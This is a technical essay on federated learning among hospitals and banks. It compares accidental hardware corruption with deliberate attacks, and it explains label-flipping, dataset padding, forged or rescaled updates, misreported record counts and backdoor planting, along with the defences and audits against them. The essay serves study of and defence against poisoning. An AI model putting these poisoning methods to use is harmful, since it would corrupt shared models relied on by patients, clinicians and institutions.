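An update does not show whether it was corrupted by accident or on purpose, but intent affects how much harm the corruption does. A hardware fault occurs wherever the chip is weak, and most of the resulting errors do little. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped each of the 32 bits in a GPU register, one per training run, and found that 22 of the flips had no noticeable effect. An attacker would avoid those 22 bits and choose ones that affect training.

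Independence makes hardware faults easy to outnumber. Suppose each of ten hospitals has a 1% chance of a faulty GPU during training. The chance that two or more have one is

$$1 - 0.99^{10} - 10 \cdot 0.01 \cdot 0.99^{9} \approx 0.004,$$

so a rule that tolerates one bad hospital would be sufficient in 99.6% of cases. This reasoning collapses if the hospitals share a cause. If four of them install the same faulty release of the software that prepares scans, all four send updates that are wrong in the same way. Krum can tolerate at most three bad members out of ten, so one programmer's mistake can exceed its limit without any conspiracy. A logic bug in a popular chip could in principle do the same. It would probably affect only a few unusual calculations, which makes shared software the more serious worry.

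Hardware faults can look adaptive even though they are not. Lei and colleagues found that one GPU made errors only when the numbers it multiplied fell within certain ranges. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on a pair of language models, mentions a faulty machine that had caused only subtle symptoms in earlier runs because the numbers inside those models were smaller. A new defence might change the range of the numbers and so start or stop the errors, but the fault does not adjust itself to evade the defence. A threshold set from past faults should therefore keep working against similar ones, whereas an attacker who learns the threshold can stay just below it. Shejwalkar and colleagues did this with poisoned data, adjusting the number of flipped labels to suit the server's aggregation rule.

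Gaps between faults give a model time to recover. Altenbernd and colleagues injected the same fault at different rates and measured the prediction error after 1,000 training steps. The error was 4.30 without faults, 7.38 with a fault in every step, 4.77 with a fault in one step in ten, and 4.33 with a fault in one step in a hundred. Defective chips vary widely in how often they err, as the GPUs at ByteDance show, and only those that err rarely leave the model long gaps in which to recover. A hospital with poisoned records trains on them in every round, so the model has no such gaps.

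### A flipped bit and a flipped label

The textbook hardware fault is a flipped bit, and arithmetic explains why it can be so conspicuous. Computers store a number in a binary version of scientific notation, as a sign, a fraction $f$ between 1 and 2, and an exponent. In bfloat16, a format common in training, the exponent has eight bits $b_0$ to $b_7$, and the stored number is

$$x = \pm f \cdot 2^{E - 127}, \qquad E = \sum_{j=0}^{7} b_j\, 2^{j}.$$

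Flipping bit $b_j$ changes $E$ by $2^j$. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this multiplies the number by $2^{2^j}$ if the bit was 0 and divides it by the same factor if the bit was 1.

A parameter change of 0.01 equals $1.28 \cdot 2^{-7}$, and its exponent is stored as 120, or 01111000 in binary. If the leading 0 flips to a 1, the value grows by a factor of $2^{128}$, to about $3.4 \cdot 10^{36}$. If one hospital in ten sends this value, the plain average for that parameter is about $3.4 \cdot 10^{35}$ and the model is useless. But even the simplest check on size would catch the error, since honest values are near 0.01.

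Flipping any of the other seven exponent bits changes the value far less. Flipping one of the three zeros at the end gives 0.02, 0.04 or 0.16, and flipping one of the four ones gives 0.00004 or less. Nobody would notice such a value among millions of parameters, and it would do little harm.

Wrong labels cannot produce anything like $10^{36}$. Suppose the model gives a scan a probability $p$ of showing a tumour, and let $y$ be 1 if the label is "tumour" and 0 if it is "no tumour". With the usual measure of prediction error, each correction to the model is proportional to $p - y$, which lies between −1 and 1 whatever the label. If the model gives $p = 0.9$ to a group of tumour scans, correct labels yield $0.9 - 1 = -0.1$, which pushes $p$ upwards. Now let an attacker flip one label in five. The average becomes

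$$0.8 \cdot (0.9 - 1) + 0.2 \cdot (0.9 - 0) = +0.1 .$$

Flipping a label reverses the direction of the correction to the model without changing its size. This is only approximate, because the correction to each parameter also depends on the scan, but it explains why the size of an update alone does not reveal an attacker. However, Shejwalkar and colleagues observe that flipping more labels makes the update larger, so an attacker who flips many labels is easier to detect than one who flips fewer.

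Real hardware faults are often more complicated than a single flipped bit. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports a simulation of faults in a GPU's circuits, which took over three million simulator hours. Some faults produced infinity, zero or "not a number", the code for an undefined result, and those that flipped bits usually flipped more than one. An undefined value is even easier to catch than a huge one, because any average that includes it is also undefined.

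Training software can also hide an outlier before the server sees it. Many programs use gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit. In the experiments by Altenbernd and colleagues, the gradient's length was normally about 2, but some faults raised it to between 100 and $10^{19}$. Clipping reduced it to 1. If one corrupted number accounts for nearly all of the length, the shrunken gradient changes that parameter and almost nothing else. If the length is infinite, clipping sets the whole gradient to zero. In either case, a hospital that takes 100 steps per round would lose most or all of one step, and its update would look normal.

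An inconspicuous fault can be more harmful than a conspicuous one. Xia and colleagues injected faults into different parts of small language models. The largest immediate jumps in prediction error mostly faded. Faults in the part that determines which words the model relates to one another caused modest jumps but left the largest error at the end of training. A server that checks only for large, sudden jumps would miss these faults.

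### Whether a detector can tell them apart

Shejwalkar and colleagues claim that untargeted attacks and Byzantine failures are indistinguishable to a detector. In one sense this is true by definition, because a Byzantine failure can produce any update, including the one an attacker would choose, and a detector that uses only the update's values must classify identical updates the same way. The claim is also sound guidance for a server that only has to decide whether to include an update in the average, since a bad update does the same damage whatever caused it.

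It is much weaker as a claim about the failures that happen in practice, because these are not arbitrary. A single value of $10^{36}$ in an otherwise ordinary update points strongly to a fault, since an attacker gains nothing from an update that any size check will reject. A client's past updates are also evidence. If a hospital's updates are wrong now and then, in no consistent direction, a failing chip is a reasonable guess. A steady push in one direction suggests bad records or an attack. An attacker could imitate the irregular pattern, but would do much less damage that way.

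Honest errors in the data are the hardest to tell from an attack. If overworked radiologists and bribed ones make the same mistakes, the resulting updates are the same in every round, so the server can't distinguish them by comparing past updates. The faults that are easiest to tell from an attack are ones the server would have rejected anyway.

Data centres can find faulty chips with a method that federations can't copy. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) describes how Meta compares the results of all the GPUs in one machine and removes the machine from service if one GPU's result differs from all the others. This works because the GPUs perform the same calculation, whereas hospitals train on different scans, so their updates are expected to differ.

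### Recomputing a suspicious update

A hospital can instead repeat the training round on another machine and compare the new update with the one it sent. To do this, it must have kept everything an honest update depends on: the global model, its records, the training software and the random choices made in training, such as the order of the scans.

Ma and colleagues confirmed that healthy machines of the same kind, running the same program in the same order, give exactly the same results. They found that a check that needed less computation did not detect silent corruption reliably, and concluded that recomputation may be the best way to detect it. Altenbernd and colleagues also used recomputation to correct the damage. In their smallest model, injected faults raised the prediction error after 10,000 steps from 3.50 to 3.61, and repeating each suspicious step brought it back to 3.50. Monitoring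 for suspicious steps slowed training by about 1%.

Recomputation does nothing against poisoned data. The software reads the same false labels, performs the same correct arithmetic and arrives at the same harmful update. The test therefore narrows down where the problem lies without revealing anyone's intentions:

| Cause | Rerun with approved software on healthy hardware | What to examine next |
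|---|---|---|
| Defective GPU | different update | the GPU, under the same workload |
| Forged update or altered software | different update | the installed program and the access logs |
| Poisoned records | same update | the labels, and who changed them |
| Honest labelling mistakes | same update | the labels, and how staff assign them |
| Bug in the approved software | same update | other members that use the same version |

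The rerun must start from a fresh copy of the software, because a copy altered by an intruder would produce the same corrupted result again. It should also use the same type of GPU. Meta trained models on chips from two manufacturers and found differences of up to 0.3% in prediction error, even without a fault. A tolerance wide enough to allow for such differences could hide a small fault. The rerun must also keep random choices and the order of additions fixed, which Zheng and colleagues found changed the time per step by at most 0.01%.

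A different result can come from a software bug as well as a faulty chip. The developers of the Laguna models introduced similar comparisons to catch defective GPUs, and also found bugs in their own software that made supposedly identical calculations diverge. A faulty chip can also pass a diagnostic test. Lei and colleagues estimate that standard diagnostics find about 70% of faulty GPUs, while Zheng and colleagues found that synthetic tests missed more than 60%. The hospital should therefore save the update it originally sent, because that update still contains the error, while a GPU that errs once in 100 million tries will almost certainly work correctly during an inspection.

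The other members also have to trust whoever runs the test. They can't repeat the round themselves because the scans cannot leave the hospital. Hospital managers who forged an update could claim that the rerun matched, or admit to a mismatch and blame a faulty GPU. An outside auditor working on the hospital's premises could rule out both claims.

The right response depends on the result. If a GPU is at fault, the hospital replaces it, and the federation goes back to a global model from before the errors began. If the rerun reproduces the update, replacing hardware won't help, and the hospital should stop contributing until someone has checked its records. It should also preserve the altered labels as evidence before correcting them. If the approved software is at fault, the other members need to know immediately, because their updates may also be wrong.

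Checking a random sample of records can make an attack look like carelessness. Suppose an attacker has mislabelled 20 of the hospital's 25 scans of a rare tumour. If independent radiologists relabel a random sample of 200 of its 1,000 scans, they will find about four of the wrong labels, an ordinary-looking error rate of 2%. If they relabel every scan of each rare tumour, they will find 20 errors out of 25 in one group. One badly trained doctor could also have made these errors. The archive's log of who changed which labels, and when, is better evidence of intent than anything in the update.

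## What poisoned data can do compared with forged updates

An attacker who can forge a hospital's update can carry out any data-poisoning attack without touching the hospital's records. The attacker prepares a poisoned dataset $D'$, runs the agreed training procedure on it, and sends the result, $T(w_t, D')$. The server receives the same update it would have received if the hospital had trained on $D'$. *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats data poisoning as a special case of Byzantine failure.

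It is much less obvious that poisoned data can do everything a forged update can. To match a forger's harmful update, an attacker who controls only the records would need a dataset from which the hospital's unaltered software computes the same update or an equally harmful one. If such datasets usually exist, the other members gain little by making sure that nobody tampers with the software.

### What one record contributes

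Logistic regression, one of the simplest models for yes-or-no questions, allows an exact comparison. It describes a scan by a list of numbers $x$, multiplies each number by a parameter, and adds the products to get a score $z = w \cdot x$. It then turns the score into a probability, $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. For a scan with label $y$, the gradient of the prediction error is

$$(p - y)\,x .$$

The gradient from one record is $(p - y)x$. For a tumour scan with $p = 0.9$, this is $-0.1x$ with the correct label and $+0.9x$ with the flipped one, so the flipped record lowers $p$ nine times as strongly as the correct one raises it. Both gradients lie on the line through $x$, and neither is longer than $x$. A client that forges its update can send $1{,}000x$, or a vector unrelated to any scan.

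The flipped record loses its advantage as the attack succeeds. When $p$ falls, the force of a flipped label, $p$, shrinks and the force of a correct one, $1 - p$, grows. Take a group of tumour scans that all look alike, let every hospital take one step per round, and let $q$ be the share of the total weight that falls on flipped labels. The forces balance when

$$(1 - q)(p - 1) + q\,p = 0, \qquad \text{that is, when } p = 1 - q .$$

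If one hospital in ten flips all its labels, the model ends up 90% sure that a scan with a tumour shows one, instead of nearly certain. An attacker who only flips labels needs more than half the weight to make the model call these scans healthy. An attacker who forges updates can move the predicted tumour probability $p$ to any value in one round with only a tenth of the weight, by enlarging its update until it outweighs those of the other nine hospitals.

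An attacker who targets only one kind of scan needs fewer poisoned records to outnumber the honest ones. Suppose nine honest hospitals each hold 25 scans of a rare tumour, for a total of 225. If a tenth hospital includes 226 mislabelled scans of that tumour among its 1,000 records, it has more influence than the other nine combined on how the model classifies the tumour, although its overall weight is still 0.1.

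Ordinary limits on the inputs restrict the data poisoner further. If every number in $x$ lies between 0 and 1, as pixel values often do, no entry of the gradient can exceed 1 in size. With a step size of 0.01 and 100 steps per round, the hospital can change a parameter by at most 1, and the server's weighting reduces that to 0.1. For comparison, Shejwalkar and colleagues attack the plain average by multiplying a forged update by a constant such as $10^{20}$.

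Even an attacker who can put any numbers into $x$ cannot produce some vectors. For a single record, $w \cdot (p - y)x$ equals $(p - y)z$, which never falls below about −0.28. It reaches that minimum when the label is 1 and the score $z$ is about 1.28, or when the label is 0 and the score is about −1.28. Averaging over many records cannot lower it further. A forger can send a vector $g$ with $w \cdot g = -5$, which would sharply inflate the model's existing parameters, but no set of records can produce that vector in one training step.

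### The max function

Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate the same restriction with the function $f(a, b) = \max(a, b)$. If $a$ is the larger number, a small increase in $a$ raises the result by the same amount, and a small increase in $b$ doesn't change it. The gradient with respect to each number is therefore 1 or 0. A data poisoner can't choose values that make the software compute a gradient of 5 or −1, but a forger can report one.

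The example is relevant because many neural networks apply $\max(0, z)$ at each of their internal units. It shows that some forged gradients have no counterpart in data, but not that an attacker needs them. Training multiplies the gradient of the max function by the gradients of everything that comes after it. If the prediction error is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\max(a, b) - t)^2$, where $t$ is the answer recorded as correct, the gradient with respect to the larger number is $\max(a, b) - t$, which a false answer of −1,000 makes very large.

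Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, give a more general reason to expect that poisoned data can do less than forged updates. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, and a typical network has far more parameters, so the gradients that one such image can produce are a small fraction of the vectors a forger could send. Using several images at once widens the range of possible gradients, and the attacker only has to find a harmful one among them.

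### The number of records

A data poisoner can also increase its influence by adding records. In the earlier example of unequal hospitals, a hospital that enters 9,000 records has half the weight when nine others hold 1,000 each. If it flips all 9,000 labels in the logistic example, $p$ falls to 0.5, so the model's output no longer indicates whether these scans show a tumour.

The extra records also give the hospital nine times as many batches, so its software takes 900 training steps per round instead of 100. Its model ends up further from the one it received, though not nine times as far, because each step changes the model less once it fits the false labels. On images of handwritten characters, Shejwalkar and colleagues found that training on more label-flipped data made the resulting model worse. The larger update would help the attacker even if the server gave every client the same weight.

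The extra records need not be new. An attacker at a hospital with 1,000 scans could enter each one nine times. Shejwalkar and colleagues enlarged their poisoned datasets by pooling the data of all the compromised clients and adding random noise to make further examples, and they flipped the labels. Adding noise also keeps a simple search for duplicates from finding the copies.

Lying about the record count is a different attack, and a mild form of model poisoning, because it departs from the prescribed procedure. The hospital's records may all be genuine, and training still produces the update. Only the count sent with it is false. A hospital that holds 1,000 records and reports 9,000 gets the same weight of one half, but it takes only 100 steps per round. The lie multiplies the hospital's own weight by five and cuts the combined weight of the others from 0.9 to 0.5. A forger who multiplied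 the update by five would leave the others' weight at 0.9.

Padding a dataset with false records requires different access from lying about its size. A contractor who supplies labelled scans can add thousands of false ones, and the hospital's software will count them correctly. Only someone who controls what the hospital reports can lie about the number. Automatic counting software that the hospital cannot alter would prevent that lie, but the contractor could still add false scans.

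Belgoumri, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2024) point out in *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* that bad data are easier to detect in distributed training when every machine can see the dataset.

Shejwalkar and colleagues put the practical limit on a poisoned dataset at 100 times the size of the average client's. That limit is high for a small federation. If one hospital in ten entered 100,000 records and the other nine held 1,000 each, its weight would be 100,000/109,000, or 92%.

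### The equivalence theorem

In one setting, poisoned records can take the shared model anywhere that forged updates can. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved this for personalised federated learning, in which each participant keeps a model of its own alongside the global one. If $\theta_k$ is hospital $k$'s own model and $w$ the global model, training looks for the values that minimise

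$$\sum_{k} L_k(\theta_k, D_k) + \lambda \sum_{k} \lVert w - \theta_k \rVert^2 .$$

Here $L_k$ is the loss of hospital $k$'s model, summed over the hospital's records. The other sum penalises the distance between each hospital's model and the global one, with strength $\lambda$. In each round, hospital $k$ adjusts $\theta_k$ and reports the gradient of its penalty, $g_k = 2\lambda(w_t - \theta_k)$. The server adds up the reports and subtracts $\eta$ times the total from the global model. The theorem also covers two variants in which the penalty grows roughly with the distance instead of its square.

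Suppose the honest hospitals' data is fixed and $w^*$ is any target model. If an attacker can bring the global model to $w^*$ by sending forged gradients that converge to a fixed value, then for any margin of error, however small, some poisoned dataset brings the trained global model within that margin of $w^*$. The converse also holds, so attackers can reach the same targets with forged gradients or poisoned data.

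The theorem's conditions include a convex loss, a constant server learning rate $\eta$, and forged gradients that converge. A convex loss has a bowl-shaped graph, with no separate valleys in which training could get stuck. Linear and logistic regression satisfy this condition, but neural networks do not. Because the forged gradients must converge, the theorem does not cover a forger who keeps changing direction so that the model never settles.

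The remaining condition is that if an honest hospital supplies enough records consistent with some preferred model, its own final model must closely approximate that one with high probability, whatever the other hospitals supply. Farhadkhani and colleagues call this local PAC* learning, after the standard term "probably approximately correct", and prove it for linear and logistic regression. The property is desirable because hospitals can be confident that contributing more data will give them the model they want. But an attacker can use it too, since the preferred model need not be a good one.

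The proof turns forged gradients into records in two steps, going through an intermediate attack in which the attacker sets its own $\theta$ to a chosen value and otherwise follows the procedure. Farhadkhani and colleagues call this a "model attack". It is narrower than model poisoning, which also includes forging the gradient directly.

1. Let the forged gradients settle at $g_\infty$ while the global model settles at $w^*$. The attacker looks for a model $\theta'$ from which honest software would compute the same gradient. Solving $2\lambda(w^* - \theta') = g_\infty$ gives $\theta' = w^* - g_\infty/(2\lambda)$. At $w^*$ this gradient exactly cancels those of the honest hospitals, and because the loss is convex, a point where all the gradients cancel is a minimum.
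2. The attacker generates many random inputs and labels each one as $\theta'$ would. Since the attacker's hospital now supplies plenty of data consistent with $\theta'$, the software learns a model close to $\theta'$. A small error in that model causes only a small error in the global one.

Conversely, an attacker who can forge updates can reproduce the effect of any poisoned dataset. Training on the poisoned data leads the hospital's software to some $\theta$. The attacker could have set that $\theta$ directly and sent the gradients that follow from it.

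### The experiments behind the theorem

Farhadkhani and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Ten honest participants held 6,000 images each, and an eleventh wanted the global model to read every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on, up to every 9 as a 0. They started with forged gradients. From the change in the global model over the previous round, the attacker can work out the sum $\hat{g}$ of what the others sent. It assumes that they will send much the same again and reports

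$$g = \frac{w_t - w^*}{\eta} - \hat{g},$$

which would take the global model to $w^*$ in one step if the guess were exact. A silo would have what it needs for this calculation, because it receives every global model. The attack succeeded with the squared penalty. It failed when the penalty grew with the plain distance, because no plausible report can then be longer than $\lambda$.

They then converted the attack into poisoned data. Labelling random images would have worked in principle but might have required too many, so they generated images close to the boundary where $\theta'$ assigns all ten digits equal probability. A label there reveals much more about where the boundary lies. With 2,000 such images against the honest participants' 60,000, they made the global model misclassify all ten digits as intended.

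This result came from a poisoned dataset only 3.3% the size of the honest one, but the images were not pictures of digits, and some of their pixel values lay outside the valid range. A version restricted to valid values worked equally well but needed significantly more images. The model was also a simple linear classifier, to which the theorem applies. The theorem assumes a constant learning rate, but the forged attack on MNIST worked even though the rate decreased, so a constant rate may not be essential.

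### How much data, and how implausible

The theorem places no limit on the number of false records and does not require them to look genuine. To see how much this matters, suppose ten hospitals estimate a single number, the typical stay in days after a minor operation. Nine hold 1,000 records each, all showing a stay of one day, and the tenth wants the shared estimate to be three days. For an estimate $\theta$, the prediction error on a record showing a stay of $a$ days is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - a)^2$. The table gives the stay that every false record must show.

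| False records | Personalised learning, $\lambda = 1$ | One shared model, weighted by records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 days | 18,003 days |
| 100 | 21 days | 183 days |
| 1,000 | 21 days | 21 days |
| 9,000 | 21 days | 5 days |

In the personalised system, the global estimate is the average of the ten hospitals' estimates, however many records each holds. To bring that average to 3, the attacker's estimate must be 21, because (9 × 1 + 21)/10 = 3. Even one record can hold it there if the record is extreme enough to withstand the pull of the global model. With one shared model, a hospital's influence depends on how many records it holds, and a single false record would have to show a stay of 49 years. This helps explain how 2,000 images could overcome 60,000, because the attacker had one-eleventh of the total weight regardless of how little data it held.

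Farhadkhani and colleagues note that ordinary federated learning is essentially the limit of their system as $\lambda$ goes to infinity. In the table, raising $\lambda$ moves the figures in the middle column towards those on the right. Hospitals that train one shared model are in the large-$\lambda$ case, which is less favourable to an attacker with few records.

Farhadkhani and colleagues also prove that, in linear regression with the squared penalty, one record is always enough. But the size of its inputs grows in proportion to the number of participants, $N$, and its answer in proportion to $N^2$, so they expect a basic outlier check to catch it in a large system. The attacker can instead use a number of records proportional to $N^2$, with inputs of ordinary size. A federation of ten offers less protection than a network of thousands because the attacker has fewer honest participants to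 counterbalance.

Suppose staff at the tenth hospital would question any stay longer than five days. With 1,000 false records of five days each, the attacker can raise the shared estimate to at most (9 × 1 + 5)/10 = 1.4 days under either system. With 9,000 such records and one shared model, the estimate reaches three days, although no record looks suspicious by itself. A forger can reach three days without any records, so inspecting records does not affect this attack.

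Inspecting a client's data works better when someone can establish the correct labels. Farhadkhani and colleagues were considering recommendation systems and hate speech moderation, where an attacker can always claim that its labels are its sincere opinion. But a hospital can compare a tumour label with a biopsy. Even so, a data poisoner can hand over its whole dataset and prove that it ran the training correctly, which a client that forges its updates cannot do.

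### Deep networks

The theorem does not extend directly to deep neural networks, because their loss is not convex and they have no single best set of parameters. For example, swapping two of a network's internal units, along with their connections, changes the list of parameters but not the predictions. Farhadkhani and colleagues therefore apply their method only to the last layer of a network whose other layers are already trained and fixed.

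Farhadkhani and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their attack with forged updates to the last layer succeeded, and they also constructed poisoned data for it. These data were lists of numbers that the earlier layers would pass to the last one, rather than photographs, and they acknowledge that this is not quite data poisoning. A real attacker would still have to find an image that produces each list, which is possible for some networks but hard in general.

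Bouaziz and colleagues tested whether real images could do the same to a whole network. They adapted a technique from privacy research, in which an attacker reconstructs a client's private image by adjusting an artificial one until its gradient matches the gradient the client sent. Bouaziz and colleagues matched the images to a malicious gradient instead. The attacker in the privacy research knows that a matching image exists, but a poisoner doesn't and has to settle for the closest gradient that images can produce.

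In one experiment, researchers trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and added poisoned images, all with valid pixel values, to every batch. The most effective malicious gradient came from an attack called Little Is Enough, which shifts each entry of the average honest gradient by a modest multiple of that entry's normal spread. When poisoned images made up 1% of each batch and the server used the plain average, training collapsed in three runs out of four. In a federation of ten hospitals with equal amounts of data, 1% of all the data is 10% of one hospital's.

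Forged gradients were still more dependable than poisoned images. At the same 1%, all three kinds that Bouaziz and colleagues tried reduced accuracy to about 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. Images made from the other two kinds slowed training slightly at most. The images also did not make training collapse under Adam, a common training method that rescales the gradients before each step. Even when a fifth of each batch was poisoned with the Little Is Enough images, the best accuracy under Adam fell only from 67.1% to 62.1%, although the network took 22 passes over the data to reach it instead of four.

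The attack grew weaker as the poisoned images had to look more natural. It worked best when pixels could take any value, less well when they had to stay within the valid range, and least well when every poisoned image had to stay very close to a real one. A hospital that looks at its scans would have some protection, since most of the effective images would not pass for scans.

The attacker in these experiments also had more power than someone who tampers with an archive, because it saw the network's parameters before every training step and made new images each time. To do the same at a hospital that takes 100 steps per round, an attacker would have to supply different false records at every step. An attacker who can do this probably controls the training software and could forge the update directly. Bouaziz and colleagues gave both attackers the same access to isolate the effect of having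 to work through data. They found that having to use images does not by itself protect a deep network, but they did not show that a fixed set of false records can do the same damage. They leave the case of an attacker who can make poisons only a few times to future work.

### When the server limits bad updates

Forging updates has the greatest advantage over poisoning data when the server uses a plain average, because a plain average accepts an update of any size. The advantage shrinks when the server uses a robust aggregation rule. In their 2024 paper, Farhadkhani and colleagues concluded that, for a large class of problems, defending against arbitrary updates is not excessive even if the real threat is poisoned data.

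Suppose $f$ of $n$ hospitals are corrupted. Let $\zeta^2$ limit how much the honest hospitals' gradients differ from one another, and let $\mu$ measure how steeply the error rises away from its minimum. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that poisoned data alone can force any training method of the usual kind to accept an extra error of the order of

$$\frac{f}{n} \cdot \frac{\zeta^2}{\mu} .$$

A version of the trimmed mean in which each hospital smooths its gradients over time provably keeps the extra error to the same order, even against forged updates. The proof requires smooth losses and a fairly regular error surface. Some non-convex models meet these conditions, but the proof does not cover deep networks in general.

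The argument for the lower limit is that the server cannot tell a poisoned hospital from an unusual one. Suppose nine hospitals report short stays and the tenth reports long ones. The tenth may have poisoned its data, in which case the server should ignore it. Or it may be honest and treat sicker patients, while one of the nine has replaced its own data with records that resemble the majority's. In both cases the attacker changes only its records and the server receives the same updates, so any answer the server gives is wrong in at least one of them.

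The 2022 equivalence theorem implies a similar limit for personalised learning, because it extends earlier impossibility results for forged updates to poisoned data. If one in ten participants is corrupted, no algorithm can guarantee that the distance between the global model and the average of the honest participants' preferred models will be less than one ninth of the largest distance between any two of those preferred models.

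In a small federation, the damage from the two attacks can be of the same order and still differ greatly. With one corrupted hospital in ten, the constants in the 2024 proofs give a lower limit of about $0.03\,\zeta^2/\mu$ on the damage from poisoned data and an upper limit of about $3.8\,\zeta^2/\mu$ on the damage from forged updates. The true values may be much closer together, but the proofs would allow forged updates to do over a hundred times as much damage. The proofs do rule out a gap that grows without limit, like the one under the plain average.

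The 2024 paper also compares concentrated with scattered poisoning. An attacker might corrupt all the data at one hospital in ten, or a dishonest labelling contractor might corrupt a tenth of the records at every hospital. The extra error is of the order of $0.1\,\zeta^2/\mu$ in the concentrated case and $0.1\,\sigma^2/\mu$ in the scattered one, where $\sigma^2$ bounds how much the gradients of individual records differ within a hospital. Farhadkhani and colleagues conclude that concentrated poisoning is more harmful when the hospitals' data are heterogeneous. Their formula supports this only if $\zeta^2$ is larger than $\sigma^2$, meaning that hospitals differ more from one another than records within a hospital do. Otherwise, scattered poisoning could be more harmful.

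## Why data poisoning is considered the most realistic attack

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that data poisoning is the only practical attack among silos, because forging an update requires control of a silo's computers and they think almost no attacker will get it. Forged updates can, however, do everything that poisoned records can, and far more when the server takes a plain average of the updates.

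Kairouz and colleagues had suggested something similar in 2019, that many more clients might be open to data poisoning than to model poisoning, especially among phones. According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, an attacker could realistically poison the data of up to 0.1% of phones but forge the updates of only 0.01%. They took these figures from surveys and discussions among specialists. They make an argument about silos but give no such figures for them.

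### The argument step by step

1. To forge updates effectively, an attacker must break into a silo's systems and stay there for a long time, because the attacker has to keep adjusting the forgery as training proceeds.
2. Silos are large organisations, such as banks, with professionally maintained software. Strangers will rarely get in and stay in.
3. Members are unlikely to cheat, because contracts bind them. A plausible scheme needs a strong incentive, such as money, and either several members who are willing to break their contracts together or one that is willing to hack and risk prosecution.
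4. Large data breaches do happen, but they are short-lived, and the intruders can only steal information and not change the infrastructure.
5. Bad records require none of this. A bank's customers or a hospital's patients supply the data, and the silo's own software turns it into an update.

Shejwalkar and colleagues say in their introduction that model poisoning is unlikely to be a major risk among silos, but by the end of their section on silos they call it "not practical". The first claim is weaker and much easier to defend.

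The argument was a useful correction to earlier research. Studies of untargeted attacks had mostly tested forged updates in groups of 50 to 100 clients, with 20% to 50% of the clients compromised. Those groups were the size of a cross-silo federation, where Shejwalkar and colleagues think forged updates are the least likely kind of attack.

*XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) also describes each silo as a trusted organisation with robust defences and regular monitoring, and calls it extremely difficult to breach several of them. But it uses this to argue against attacks that need several silos at once. In a federation of ten equally weighted hospitals, an attacker who breaches one has a tenth of the weight, which is enough to ruin the model under a plain average.

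Shejwalkar and colleagues also make an economic argument about phones that seems stronger than the one about security. Forging updates on many phones takes a skilled team, and such a team could earn more by stealing passwords, committing bank fraud or spreading ransomware. The same is true of silos. An intruder who controls a bank's servers could earn more from other crimes than from making the bank's fraud detector slightly worse. This holds even if the bank's security is poor, but only for attackers who want money quickly. A fraud ring that wants its own payments to pass unnoticed for years has a reason to attack the model itself.

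### From eight threat models to two

Before discussing silos, Shejwalkar and colleagues narrow down the attackers worth studying. They assume that the attacker wants to lower accuracy in general and can read the honest data of the compromised clients but nobody else's. That leaves the eight threat models mentioned earlier, which the paper lists in a table. The descriptions of these models are more reliable than their labels, because the paper uses "T4" for the blind data poisoner in its text and for the update forger in its table.

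| Corrupts | Sees the model | Acts | Verdict of Shejwalkar and colleagues | Among silos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| updates | no | once | impossible, since control of the client reveals the model | rare: someone who intercepts only outgoing updates |
| updates | no | repeatedly | impossible, since control of the client reveals the model | rare: someone who intercepts only outgoing updates |
| updates | yes | once | unreasonable, since repeating the attack is stronger | plausible for an intruder who expects to be caught soon |
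| updates | yes | repeatedly | practical on phones | possible for insiders and patient intruders |
| data | no | once | practical | practical, above all for suppliers of data or labels |
| data | no | repeatedly | impractical, since the attacker has no current model to adapt to | plausible for bank customers, who see which payments the bank blocks |
| data | yes | once | unreasonable, since forging updates is stronger | plausible for staff who cannot change the software |
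| data | yes | repeatedly | unreasonable, since forging updates is stronger | plausible for any member that must run audited software |

Three of these verdicts assume that an attacker will always choose the strongest method available. For an attacker who sees the model but corrupts only data, this assumption makes sense only if everyone who can see the model can also forge updates. That is true on a phone. The model that suggests words to the user is not the one in training, so an attacker can't learn about the model in training by typing and watching the suggestions. The attacker has to break into the device, and can then change the update as well. In a hospital, however, a doctor who tests each new global model may be able to edit labels but may have no access to the training software needed to forge updates.

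Whether an attack can be ruled out also depends on the attacker's goal. Kairouz and colleagues note that a single forged update can be enough to plant a backdoor. A hospital intruder who wants a backdoor and has one day before the last round therefore has good reason to forge one update.

### What a silo's data poisoner can see

The data poisoning attacker that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic knows the server's aggregation rule and the honest data of the clients it has compromised, but not the parameters of the global model. In one version of their attack, the attacker trains a substitute model to choose its poisoned data, and the attack weakens if the substitute differs in structure from the global model.

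A silo doesn't need a substitute model to test attacks on, because the server sends it the real one in every round. It also has the approved training software and its own genuine records. Suppose the management of one hospital wants the model to miss a certain kind of tumour. Before a round, it can prepare 50 versions of its dataset, each with different labels changed, and run the approved software on all of them. It can estimate the other hospitals' updates by training on its own honest records. It then submits the update that does the most harm without having an unusually large norm, and that update is still a correct result of training on the altered dataset.

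Raj P V and colleagues describe a data poisoning method that adapts in this way, using the latest global parameters to generate new false samples as training proceeds. Such an attack might not succeed against a working federation, but experiments with a blind attacker probably understate what a silo's own management or staff could do with data alone.

### Deniability

Farhadkhani and colleagues give a different reason to worry about poisoned data. They expect forged gradients to do the most harm, because the attacker can adapt to what it observes during training, but they also expect them to attract the most suspicion. Data poisoning looks milder but is harder to expose, because an accused participant can hand over its entire dataset and prove that it performed every calculation as agreed.

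An auditor who reruns the training round can detect a forged update because it will not match the new result, but this check misses poisoned records because the same records produce the same update. Securing the calculation doesn't prevent poisoning either. Farhadkhani and colleagues point out that the attack works just as well if all participants send their data to a trusted central computer that does all the training.

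The poisoner can also claim that its labels are sincere. Farhadkhani and colleagues warn that a server that discards them as outliers may silence a minority. Silos can check some labels, such as those a biopsy confirms. But doctors disagree about how severe a patient's arthritis is, and bank staff use judgement to flag suspicious payments.

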